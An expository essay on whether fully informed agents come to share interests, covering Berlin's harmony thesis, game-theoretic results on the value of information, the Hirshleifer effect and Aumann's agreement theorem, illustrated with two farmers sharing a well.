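# Whether Better-Informed Agents Come to Share the Same Interests

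## What it means for interests to conflict and for agents to become informed

Philosophers have long asked whether conflict between people rests on misunderstanding. One old answer is that people fight because they are wrong about the world, each other or what would be good for them, and that knowledge would correct these mistakes and leave nothing to fight over. Philosophers and economists use the word "agent" for anything that has aims and acts on them, including companies, states and AI systems, and the claim extends to these as well. If it is true, education would be enough to bring peace, but otherwise even agents who understand everything will need some way to settle who gets what.

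In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin set out the thesis in order to question it, and he stated it more plainly than most of the people who believed it. He traced it from Socrates through Spinoza, Hegel and Marx. As he read them, its defenders hold that the ends of all rational beings fit into one harmonious pattern. Conflict arises only where reason clashes with something irrational or half-rational, so wholly rational beings could not conflict. On this view, even the wish to dominate other people is a symptom of irrationality that the right theory can explain and the right treatment can cure.

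Berlin also reconstructed the argument behind this view. Its premises are that every genuine question about how people should live has one true answer, and that no truth can contradict another. It follows that the right answer to one person's problem cannot conflict with the right answer to another's, so there must be an order that satisfies both and that people can discover.

### Three quarrels over a well

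Ann and Ben farm neighbouring fields and are quarrelling over water from the well they share. Their quarrel could be one of three kinds.

In version (a), Ann and Ben both want to pump exactly as much water each week as the well replaces. Ann thinks it replaces 50 units a week, and Ben thinks 30. They can settle the disagreement by measuring the level on two successive Mondays.

In version (b), Ann and Ben agree about the refill rate, but a wetland downstream depends on the overflow. Ann thinks the wetland matters more than a larger crop, and Ben thinks the reverse. They might learn from a survey that the wetland feeds the well, which would give Ben his own reason to keep it wet. Or they might learn everything about the herons, the soil and the price of barley and still disagree.

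In version (c), it is late August, ten units of water remain, and Ann and Ben each want all ten for their own field. Both know how much water there is, what each field would yield and how badly the other needs it, so Ann is not making a mistake that Ben could point out to her. They might still learn something that ends the conflict, such as that it will rain on Thursday, but there may be no such fact to learn.

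Professional mediators sort disputes in much the same way. The University of Western Ontario's teaching page *Sources of Conflict* describes a scheme by Christopher Moore, who wrote a handbook on mediation. Moore separates conflicts over data, values, interests, relationships and structures, and recommends a different response to each. He expects evidence about the world to settle only data conflicts, and advises the parties to agree on how to collect and assess it or to bring in an expert. Parties to a value conflict may have to agree to disagree or look for a larger goal they share. When interests clash, he advises the parties to clarify what they want and look for a deal that gives each side some of it.

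In ethics, the philosopher Charles Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Most moral arguments involve both. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his position, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and this can help resolve disagreements in attitude, but people who agree on every fact may still have opposed attitudes.

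Real quarrels also mix these versions of conflict, which can make them harder to settle. *Nature conservation versus climate protection*, a study of environmental disputes, treats clashing goals as negotiable as long as they don't rest on conflicting values. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a set of propositions in the sociology of conflict, holds that a fight over a scarce resource grows more intense when the parties explicitly derive their positions from a disagreement about values. If Ann claims the last ten units of water because she thinks Ben's way of farming is wrong, splitting them becomes harder than if she merely wants the water.

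### Agreeing completely and still competing

Two agents disagree about the good when they hold incompatible views of what is valuable. They have a conflict of interest when they rank possible outcomes differently, so that one can gain at the other's expense. Disagreement about the good can occur without a conflict of interest, and vice versa.

| | Conflict of interest | No conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
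| **Agree about the good** | Two egoists both believe that each person should seek their own pleasure. One seat is left at the game. | Ann and Ben both want the valley's harvest to be as large as possible, whoever's field it grows in. |
| **Disagree about the good** | Ann puts the wetland above crops, Ben puts crops above the wetland, and one well must serve both. | A hermit thinks solitude the best life and an innkeeper thinks company is. Each lives accordingly, many miles apart. |

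The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) is the source of the example of the seat at the game. An ethical egoist holds that each person ought to do whatever best serves their own interest. If going to a hockey game would serve A and B equally well but only one seat remains, critics say egoism is inconsistent because it recommends an impossible state of affairs. The egoist can reply that the theory contains separate advice for A and for B, with no neutral ranking of outcomes and no verdict on both attending. It is also not odd for A to think that B ought to take the seat while hoping that B does not, since players of games often see what their opponent would be wise to do and hope the opponent misses it.

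The argument that Berlin reconstructed fails here. According to the egoist, "A ought to go" and "B ought to go" are both true and don't contradict each other, but only one of them can get a seat, so their wants still conflict. Anyone who thinks that knowledge ends conflict therefore needs to argue for a further premise, that fully rational agents would not have aims like the egoist's.

The hermit and the innkeeper show that harmony does not require agreement. Their harmony depends on what their ideals are about. If the hermit wants everyone to live in solitude, each party at the inn counts as a loss to him, however far away he lives. Ann and Ben could also disagree and still get along while living close together. Once they learn that the wetland feeds the well, Ann wants it wet for the herons and Ben wants it wet for the barley, so they rank the options identically while still disagreeing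 about what is valuable.

### Aims that mention their owner

The two egoists differ from the two farmers who want a large total harvest in the form of their aims. One can state an *agent-neutral* aim, such as "that there be less suffering" or "that the valley's harvest be large", without mentioning whose it is. An *agent-relative* aim, such as "that I suffer less" or "that my field get the water", refers to its holder.

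The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who gave it a logical form in 1970; Derek Parfit later supplied the names. On Nagel's account a general principle stands behind every reason. Take a person, *p*, who has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two different principles could be at work:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
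- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The condition about someone's happiness does not contain *p*, so it gives a reason to anybody who can bring *A* about, and a call to a stranger would do just as well if it produced as much happiness. The condition about *p*'s friend does contain *p*, so a passer-by who could make the same call may have no reason to. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives all agents common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. Utilitarianism, which says everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral, and egoism is agent-relative.

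Agent-neutral aims can conflict, as "that the wetland flourish" and "that the crops be large" do in version (b). But agents who hold the *same* agent-neutral aims, weigh them alike and agree on the facts will rank outcomes alike. Agents who hold the same agent-relative aim can be bitter rivals. Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he wanted the same thing as Charles V, because each wanted Milan for himself.

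"Wanting the same thing" is ambiguous, and the philosopher David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses a cake to distinguish its meanings. If Ann and Ben both want Ann to have the larger slice, they want the same state of the world. If each wants the larger slice for themselves, their desires match only in first-person content, which philosophers call *de se*. And they might agree about what each of them has reason to do, however much their desires differ. The convergence thesis claims that all agents would have the same desires if they were fully informed and fully rational. Its defender Michael Smith has the *de se* reading in mind, so agents whose desires converged in his sense could still be in conflict over the cake.

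### What the payoffs look like

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, which are numbers for how well each agent does by its own standards. Suppose the last ten units in version (c) would produce the following harvests, in sacks of barley. A field benefits most from its first soaking, so half the water yields more than half the crop.

| What happens to the water | Ann's harvest | Ben's harvest | Total |
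|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes all ten units | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each takes five | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben takes all ten units | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both pump at once and foul the well | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If each farmer cares only about their own harvest, fouling the well is wasteful, because an even split would leave both better off. In each of the other three outcomes, neither farmer can gain unless the other loses, so those three make up the *Pareto frontier*. Knowledge can easily help Ann and Ben reach the frontier, for instance if they learn what happens when both pump at once. Which of the three outcomes they should choose is a separate question. *Cooperation, negotiation, and conflicts of interest*, a CORE Econ textbook unit, gives the example of two friends who find a $100 note in the street. They will probably share it, since leaving it there or tearing it in a fight would be silly, but their interests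 still conflict over how to divide it.

Suppose both farmers care only about the total. Each farmer's payoff is then the figure in the last column, both rank the even split first, and the frontier shrinks to that single outcome. They have a *shared interest*, meaning they rank all outcomes the same way. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), a game theory paper, uses a stricter definition that requires the players' payoffs to be equal in every outcome. Such a game always has at least one outcome that is best for every player, and no player can do better by departing from it alone.

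Two agents can want the same thing without sharing an interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, distinguishes two agents who both want a prize that only one can win from teammates who win it together or not at all. Only the teammates share an interest, and human teammates rarely share it fully, since each may also care about who scores the winning point. It is much easier to give several AI systems exactly the same goal. Even so, agents with the same goal can get in each other's way, as when one opens a sluice that another has just closed. The survey calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals. According to the survey, miscoordination should fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but conflict may get worse as they become more capable.

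Most situations lie between shared interest and total opposition. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains, considers the simplest games, which have two players with two options each. If only the order of each player's preferences counts, there are 144 of these games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Version (c) does too, because Ann and Ben are opposed over who gets the water but would both rather split it than foul the well. So finding something to cooperate on is not evidence that two agents have the same interests.

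### Facts, reasoning and imagination

"Informed", like "interest", can mean different things. In its thinnest sense, an agent becomes informed by learning facts, and a *fully informed* agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. This is a much higher standard than being rational. In Sobel's example, a person leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds. Leaving is rational on the evidence, but if there is no fire, a fully informed person might have stayed at their desk.

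An agent can also reason better from the facts it already has. Smith, building on Bernard Williams, requires a fully rational agent to deliberate correctly as well as to have the right beliefs. Sobel explains that correct deliberation includes choosing effective means and working out what an aim amounts to in practice, such as what would make for an entertaining evening. Smith adds that the agent must be free of depression and apathy, and must care whether its desires are coherent and justified.

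An agent can also become informed by grasping what a life is like from the inside. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes theories on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she comprehended her situation and her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively". Those theories concern the lives she might lead herself, but the same capacity, applied to someone else's life, would let Ann appreciate what it is like to be Ben.

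These improvements could affect different versions of the quarrel over the well. Measurement ends the quarrel in version (a). In version (b), better reasoning might show Ben that his own love of the valley's quiet commits him to the wetland. In version (c), Ann already knows that the field is Ben's only income. Vividly imagining what that is like might make her want the water less, or she might feel sorry for him and still want it just as much.

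A careless definition of "informed" can settle the question in advance. As Sobel remarks, one could count people as having deliberated properly only if they reach certain approved conclusions, and then all proper deliberators would agree. Berlin feared the political form of this reasoning, in which a ruler who is sure that his law is rational infers that anyone who objects to it must be irrational, and sets about repressing the irrational part of that person. A fair test of the thesis needs a definition of "informed" that allows an informed person to dissent.

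### Three strengths of the thesis

The *strong thesis* is that conflict between fully informed agents is incoherent, like a dispute over which prime number is the largest. The *middle thesis* is that informed agents could have conflicting aims, but their aims in fact converge. The *weak thesis* is that their aims may still differ, but informed agents find it worthwhile to act as if they shared a single aim.

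A single coherent case of fully informed rivals would refute the strong thesis, and the two egoists with one seat look like such a case. Defenders of the thesis must show that wanting the seat for oneself is confused. Some argue that the boundary between one self and another is less deep than it appears. Others hold, with the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, that a person's true good is a common good, for which people cannot compete. Arguments about what people would want after ideal reflection, or after imagining themselves in each other's place, bear on the middle thesis instead. Berlin rejected the middle thesis too. In the extract published as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he argued that human ends are many and not all compatible, so conflict, and with it tragedy, can never wholly disappear from human life.

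The weak thesis could be true even if Berlin was right. It draws on the theory of bargaining and requires only that both parties see what they would lose by fighting. It also gives less assurance that they will keep cooperating. Ann and Ben may split the last ten units for years because each fears a fouled well, but if Ben drills his own well, he no longer has that reason to share.

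## When more information helps everyone and when it creates conflict

A person acting alone cannot lose by learning more, as long as the information is free, because she can always ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in the 1950s. His theorem, described in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020), is that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that one could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. For example, a weather report on a crackling radio is a garbling of the same report on a clear one, so a farmer planning her harvest alone has no reason to prefer the crackling radio.

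When two people interact, each responds to what the other knows. If Ann learns something, Ben may act differently because he knows she has learned it, and Ann cannot undo that by ignoring what she heard. Game theorists have worked out when information still helps everybody. Their models fix the payoffs, meaning how much each player values each final outcome, so information changes only what the players believe and do. The models therefore show what knowledge can do for people whose aims stay the same, but not whether learning more would change those aims.

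### An outcome that is best for everyone

Suppose floodwater will come down one of two channels, left or right, with equal probability. Ann and Ben can each clear one channel. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both clear the channel that the water takes, and 0 otherwise. If neither knows which channel that will be, the best they can do is agree on a side, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. If they toss separate coins instead, each can expect only 0.25. If both know, they can clear the correct channel and get 1 each.

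Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, proved a general theorem that covers this case. Let *G* be a game whose players are unsure of some fact, and let *S* be an *information structure*, which specifies what each player learns about that fact before acting. Together they make up a game Γ(*G*,*S*). A payoff profile lists what each player can expect to get. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Suppose that Γ(*G*,*S*) has exactly one payoff profile on its Pareto frontier, and call it *u*. Then:

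- *u* is the payoff profile of a Nash equilibrium of Γ(*G*,*S*).
- If *T* is any coarser information structure, so that the players learn less, and *v* is the payoff profile of any Nash equilibrium of Γ(*G*,*T*), then *vᵢ* ≤ *uᵢ* for every player *i*.

In the flood example, both farmers learn from *S* which channel the water will take and learn nothing from *T*. Here *u* is (1, 1) and the best *v* is (0.5, 0.5).

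If only one profile, *u*, is on the frontier, every other profile can be improved on without hurting anyone, so *u* must be the best for every player. No player can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium. Better-informed players can also ignore the extra information and do anything they could have done without it, so *u* is at least as good for each of them as anything they could have achieved before. Blackwell's lone decision-maker is a special case, because one person always has a single best payoff.

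Under the theorem, informed players can settle on the best outcome, but they may not. If Ann expects Ben to clear the wrong channel, she gains nothing by clearing the correct one alone. So it is also an equilibrium for both to clear the wrong channel, though a bad one, and they need some coordination to avoid it.

The condition is slightly weaker than shared interest, since the players need to agree only on the best outcome and may rank the others differently. It is still demanding, and Bassan and colleagues showed that it cannot be dropped. For any range of payoffs (technically, a convex polyhedron) whose Pareto frontier has more than one point, there is some game Γ(*G*,*S*) with that range of payoffs, and some coarser *T*, such that one player does better in an equilibrium of Γ(*G*,*T*) than in any equilibrium of Γ(*G*,*S*). More information may still hurt no one in some games with that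 range of payoffs, but the payoffs alone no longer guarantee this.

The theorem therefore gives little support to the view that knowledge ends conflict. It guarantees that knowledge will benefit people who already agree on the best outcome, but it gives no reason to expect that knowledge will bring other people to agree. The guarantee does not cover Ann and Ben, who have ten units of water left and each want all ten, however much they learn.

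### How knowing more can leave both players worse off

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell an example from Bassan and colleagues in which information hurts everyone. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is correct gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

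When neither player has seen the card, Player 2 does best by naming the opposite colour from Player 1, which gives each of them an even chance of $6, or $3 on average. When both have seen it, each names the true colour, because naming the other would earn nothing, and they receive $2 each. Each player therefore gets $1 less on average when both have seen the card, because the game pays out $6 in total when their answers differ and only $4 when they match.

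The informed players could get back to an average of $3 by tossing a coin to decide who names the wrong colour. But the loser would have to give up a guaranteed $2 by naming a colour he knows is wrong, so the plan fails unless the players can bind themselves to the result.

Some information can be better than none even when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Dughmi (2018), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, describes a version in which the reward for cooperating depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. The players will cooperate if they expect θ to be at least 1.

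| What both players learn about θ | When they cooperate | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they expect the average of 0 | Never | 0 |
| Its exact value | When θ is at least 1 | 1/3 |
| Only whether it is above −1 | When it is above −1 | 2/3 |

The last row works because the average of the numbers between −1 and 3 is exactly 1. An adviser who says only that the number is "above −1" tells the truth and persuades the players to cooperate in many cases where the exact figure would have deterred them. Both players do better with full disclosure than with silence, and better still with the vaguer statement.

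In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, information cannot hurt both players. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove, for a broad class of these games, that a player is never worse off for knowing more. Each player therefore wants to learn as much as possible and to keep information from the other. The risk that information will harm everyone arises when the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

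Economists have found the same pattern in models of whole markets. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) reports that research beginning with Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin has established that public information can reduce welfare when private incentives and the common good diverge. Some evidence of this exists for AI systems too. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes research in which full information about payoffs did not always help AI agents reach better outcomes.

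### Two farmers and a forecast

In the card game, information makes two players compete when they would otherwise have done well by differing. Information can also destroy an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a hailstorm will destroy either Ann's harvest or Ben's, with equal chance. The unlucky farmer will have 0 sacks and the other 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of their wealth, so an extra sack matters less the more a farmer has. Before the storm, they can agree to pool whatever survives.

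| | Lucky farmer's utility | Unlucky farmer's utility | Expected utility before the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They pool, and each has 50** | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| **They do not pool** | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both want to pool. Now suppose that before they agree to do so, a perfectly reliable forecaster announces whose field the hail will hit. The farmer whose field will be spared declines, because keeping the whole crop gives a utility of 10 and pooling gives 7.07. The forecast therefore lowers each farmer's expected utility, calculated before either knows whose field will be hit, from 7.07 to 5.

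The forecast has removed the uncertainty that made sharing attractive to both farmers, without changing the size of the harvest. A guaranteed 25 units would give a farmer a utility of 5, so each would agree to give up as much as 25 of their 50 pooled units to keep the forecaster from announcing the forecast.

Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Jack Hirshleifer. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) argues that a community of people who dislike risk and trade claims to future corn would pay an outsider not to reveal next year's conditions before the market opened. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing the possibility first.

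Hatchondo also gives a medical example. Lerman and colleagues interviewed relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 percent of them declined a free genetic test. Fear of losing health insurance was only one of the recorded reasons, so the 57 percent does not measure the size of the Hirshleifer effect. But the relatives who had this fear shared the farmers' worry that nobody can insure against an event once everyone knows whether it will happen.

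Whether a forecast does harm depends on when it arrives. If Ann and Ben sign a binding agreement on Monday, a forecast on Tuesday does no harm. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when public news arrives, in which case they have no reason to pay to suppress it.

A forecast can also make up for the lost insurance if it gives the unlucky farmer time to bring in enough of the crop. If the farmers don't pool after the warning, they are as well off as without it when the unlucky one saves about 17 units, since the average of 10 and √17 is roughly 7.07. If the warning saves more than that, both would rather have it. Hirshleifer allowed for the same kind of benefit in production, where public news lets people invest in the right thing, and this gain has to be weighed against the extra risk.

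*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models this trade-off in an economy where people cannot write contracts that depend on who turns out to be unlucky. People who know how productive their equipment will be can adjust how much they work, but they can no longer sell risky equipment at an average price because buyers also know which pieces are bad. In the model, public information is undesirable when people gain little from adjusting their work compared with trading equipment, even if the information is free and perfectly accurate.

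### What the forecast changed

Ann and Ben agreed about the facts and about what is good, both before and after the forecast. Their desires didn't change either, since each had always preferred having 100 to having 50. Before the forecast, pooling was the best way for each of them to pursue that aim, much as people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society might all choose the same rules. After the forecast, pooling was the best way for only one of them.

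The farmers cooperated while they were ignorant and stopped when they learned the truth. A believer in harmony could reply that their interests conflicted all along and that ignorance merely hid this, but would still have to concede that learning the truth ended the cooperation. The reply is right if one looks at final outcomes, since Ann always ranked "100 for me, 0 for Ben" first and Ben always ranked it last.

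If each farmer instead wants to maximize the sum of their two utilities, the lucky farmer will pool even after hearing the forecast, because pooling gives a sum of 14.14 and keeping the harvests separate gives 10. The farmers share an interest, so hearing the forecast does them no harm.

Information can also set people against each other when only some of them have it. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, everyone has a claim to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. One trader secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his claim to bad-year corn, which he alone knows to be worthless, and buys another 133 units of good-year corn. If everybody had learned the same thing, prices would have changed at once and each person would have kept their 200 units. His gain therefore comes entirely from the others. Traders have a reason to spend real resources on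 finding things out first, even when the discovery adds nothing to the harvest.

### Knowledge that others do not know about

The secret trader gained from information, while the card players lost by it. One difference is that each card player knew what the other had seen. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses a standard model of two competing manufacturers to show why this matters. Suppose the market price is 12 minus the total quantity they make, and production costs nothing. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16.

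Now suppose one manufacturer, the follower, can see the other's choice before making her own. The leader knows that she will see it, so he makes 6 units. Her best response is to make only 3, which earns her 9 and him 18. Her profit is 7 lower than it was when she couldn't see his choice. She would like to threaten to make 4 regardless, but the threat isn't credible, because once he has made 6, making 4 would lower her own profit.

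If she had looked in secret, the leader would have made 4 units as before, and she would still have earned 16. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that examples like the follower's compare two different games, because more has changed than one player's information. He placed both situations in one larger game and proved that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, summarizes the result as saying that information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

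This result applies to the agent who gains the information, and others can still lose, as the farmers' example shows. Suppose Ann secretly hears the forecast and Ben suspects nothing. If her field is safe, she refuses to pool and gets 10. If the hail will hit her field, she agrees to pool and gets 7.07. Her expected utility rises from 7.07 to 8.54, as we would expect from Neyman's theorem. Ben's falls from 7.07 to 3.54, because he now shares his harvest when his field is safe and gets nothing when it is hit.

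If Ben knows that Ann has heard the forecast, he will take her willingness to pool as a sign that his field is safe, and will refuse. So they never pool, and each expects 5. Ann is worse off than if she had never heard the forecast, because Ben knows that she did.

Neyman's theorem therefore gives little reason to expect harmony among fully informed agents. It guarantees that learning something won't make an agent worse off, but only if the others don't know the agent has learned it, and it often leaves those others worse off. Agents who are fully informed about each other know what the others have learned, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

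Full information can sometimes solve problems that arise because one side knows more than the other. Dughmi retells George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are good and half are worthless. Owners value a good car at $800 and buyers value it at $1,000. If only the owners can tell which cars are good, buyers will offer at most $500, the average value of a car to them, so owners keep the good cars. If buyers can also tell, good cars are sold, and each sale creates a gain of $200.

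Telling everyone the truth restores trade in good cars, because a good car is worth more to the buyer than to the owner even when both know everything. It does not save the farmers' agreement, because the lucky farmer had a reason to share only while he or she could still have been the unlucky one.

### When public information helps people share risk

The farmers could also avoid the Hirshleifer effect by agreeing early, but only if the lucky one keeps the agreement after the storm. *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) models people who insure each other because their incomes are sometimes high and sometimes low. Anyone may leave the arrangement for good and live on their own income. Each person receives two signals about their next income, one public and one private.

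Someone whose private signal is bad has a reason to pretend that it is good, because a person who could do well alone can demand better terms for staying. The others then have to design the contract so that no one gains by lying, which limits how much insurance it can provide. A more accurate public signal makes insurance harder by revealing who will be lucky, as Hirshleifer described, but it also leaves people less to lie about. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that the second effect outweighs the first when the private signals are accurate enough.

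Denderski and Stoltenberg then apply the model to countries that insure each other against falls in national income. In a panel of 70 countries, those with middling public data shared less risk than those with poor or good data. They attribute this pattern to differences in how secretive countries are, and estimate that better public data would improve risk sharing in every group, including those with poor data. They also find that countries could achieve ten times as much by releasing what they privately know as the International Monetary Fund could by improving its forecasts. Nobody can observe a country's secrecy directly, so Denderski and Stoltenberg infer it from the model. Their estimates therefore depend on how well the model explains why countries share risk.

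Hatchondo describes another way information can help. In his model, poor people should sell risky assets to richer people, who can better bear the risk. But a poor person tends to assume that many others are also poor and selling, so the market price looks like a bargain to her and she keeps the asset. A rich person assumes the opposite and is reluctant to buy. Better information brings their beliefs closer and makes the trade easier, but it also strengthens the Hirshleifer effect, and either effect can be larger.

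Weak enforcement can also be a reason to limit disclosure. Gaballo and Ordoñez cite work by Mikhail Golosov and Luigi Iovino on governments that insure people against unemployment. It is always best for people to reveal everything they know about their job prospects if the government can commit to a scheme in advance, but generally not if it can't.

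## Treating another person's judgement as evidence about the good

People learn from each other's opinions as well as from forecasts and measurements. If Ben has watched the well for thirty years and thinks it refills slowly, Ann has a reason to lower her estimate of the refill rate even before he explains why. If there are truths about what is good, Ben's opinion of the wetland might be evidence in the same way, and two people who took each other's opinions seriously enough might come to share one view of the good. A theorem in probability theory suggests that they would have to agree under certain conditions.

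### Why rational people cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who each assign a probability to the same claim. Both are Bayesians, meaning they start with a *prior*, the probabilities they hold before receiving evidence, and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn things. The revised probability is their *posterior*. Aumann proved that if the two have a common prior, and their posteriors for the claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if their evidence is quite different.

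Common knowledge is a stronger condition than it sounds, as a relabelled version of Aumann's example shows. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the claim is that the number is either 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. Each person's *information partition* divides the four numbers into cells, grouping together the numbers that person cannot tell apart.

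| | Cells | Probability of "1 or 4" in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| **Ben** | {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 1/3 and 1 |

Suppose the number is 1. Ann's probability is 1/2, Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Ben cannot rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Ann would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. His figure is therefore not common knowledge, and they can disagree. If Ben announces "1/3", both can rule out 4. Ann replies "1/2". She would have said 0 if the number were 3, so Ben can rule that out too and moves to 1/2, and they now agree.

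The proof starts with the true state and adds every state that Ann cannot rule out. It then adds every state that Ben could not rule out in any of those, and continues in this way until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set, *S*, contains every state compatible with what the two commonly know. It is a union of whole cells of Ann's partition and also a union of whole cells of Ben's.

1. Ann's probability for the claim *A* is common knowledge, so it is the same number, *a*, in each of her cells within *S*.
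2. In each such cell *C*, then, P(*A* and *C*) = *a* × P(*C*).
3. Adding up the cells gives P(*A* and *S*) = *a* × P(*S*), so *a* is the probability of *A* given *S*.
4. The same steps show that Ben's number, *b*, is also the probability of *A* given *S*. Since they share the prior P, *a* = *b*.

Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, illustrate the idea with an urn of black and white balls. You draw four balls in private, see three black ones, and estimate that 3/4 of the balls are black. I draw four, see one black, and estimate 1/4. Once we announce our estimates, each of us can work out what the other saw, and we both move to 1/2. We don't have to show each other our draws, and you have no reason to trust yours more just because you made them.

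Aumann's paper has a similar coin example that is more careful about the prior. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, three heads in four tosses give a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and one head in four gives 1/3. Two people with these results both move to 1/2 after exchanging estimates if each knows that the other tossed four times. If they don't know that, they may still disagree after one exchange, but further exchanges will bring them to agreement. The final estimate can also be higher than both original ones. If each person has seen a different single toss land heads, both start at 2/3 and should move up to 3/4 on hearing the other's estimate.

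According to Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, such a conversation does not have to be long. He proved that two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), however much each of them knows. Neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own latest one. Real arguments rarely go like this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagine John saying that a car is six years old and Mary saying three. Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three, which suggests that he isn't making full use of the information in her estimate.

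### Five ways to go on disagreeing about the good

Bosworth and Taylor aim the theorem at political liberalism, the view associated with John Rawls that reasonable people will always disagree about the good life but can still agree on fair terms for living together. If citizens are rational and impartial enough to agree about justice, Bosworth and Taylor ask, why wouldn't they agree about the good as well? A liberal needs a condition of the theorem that fails for the good and holds for justice. They list five conditions:

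- **Common priors.** The parties had the same starting probabilities at some point.
- **Costless communication.** Sharing opinions and revising them takes no effort.
- **Sincere and precise reports.** People say what they think, clearly enough for others to use it.
- **Claims that can be true or false.** There is something for the probabilities to be about.
- **No indexical content.** The claims do not depend on who is speaking, as "I am Ann" does.

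Bosworth and Taylor argue that only the last condition gives a good reason to keep disagreeing about the good. The difficulty of explaining a whole philosophy of life does not, because Bayesians only have to exchange verdicts, and they cite Aaronson's bound to show that complexity adds little to the communication required. Insincerity and ambiguity are at least as common in arguments about justice as in arguments about the good. During the Northern Ireland peace talks, for example, Unionists accepted Sinn Féin's eligibility for parliament on the condition that it "gave up violence". They took this to mean that Sinn Féin had agreed to decommission weapons, but it had not. Vague words can explain disputes over borderline cases, but people with rival conceptions of the good disagree about nearly every case.

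Aaronson's bound assumes a common prior, so the reply based on it is only as good as that assumption. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption in a model of people and AI systems trying to agree on the value of various objectives. With two agents and one task, his procedure needs a number of messages proportional to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²), where *D* is the number of possible states of the task. A task with forty yes-or-no features has about a trillion states. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, so no procedure can avoid the growth in messages altogether.

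High costs and insincerity only prevent people from becoming informed, and are no reason to think that informed people would disagree. The other three conditions could fail even among informed people.

### Where moral starting points come from

Aumann defended common priors with an argument he credits to John Harsanyi, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Many Bayesians reject this and allow people to start with any prior probabilities. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) offers an argument meant to persuade even these Bayesians, because it requires only that each person's own beliefs be consistent.

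People have views about how they came to think as they do. Hanson represents these by a *pre-prior*, which describes what someone would believe before knowing which prior nature was going to give them. He then imposes a condition called pre-rationality, under which a person's prior must be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. Suppose Ann has prior P and Ben has P′, and let *q* be Ann's pre-prior. For any claim *E*, pre-rationality requires:

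- *q*(*E*, given that Ann gets P and Ben gets P′) = P(*E*)
- *q*(*E*, given that Ann gets P′ and Ben gets P) = P′(*E*)

If Ann thinks that swapping the priors would not have changed how likely *E* is, the two left-hand sides are equal, so P(*E*) = P′(*E*). She can keep a different prior from Ben's only if she believes that hers came from a process that tracked the truth better.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can justify the difference by appealing to genes, because people are no more likely to inherit genes for believing in a finite universe if the universe is finite. Appealing to culture has the same problem, because children copy the adults around them, and there is little reason to think some children are better at picking out the adults who are right.

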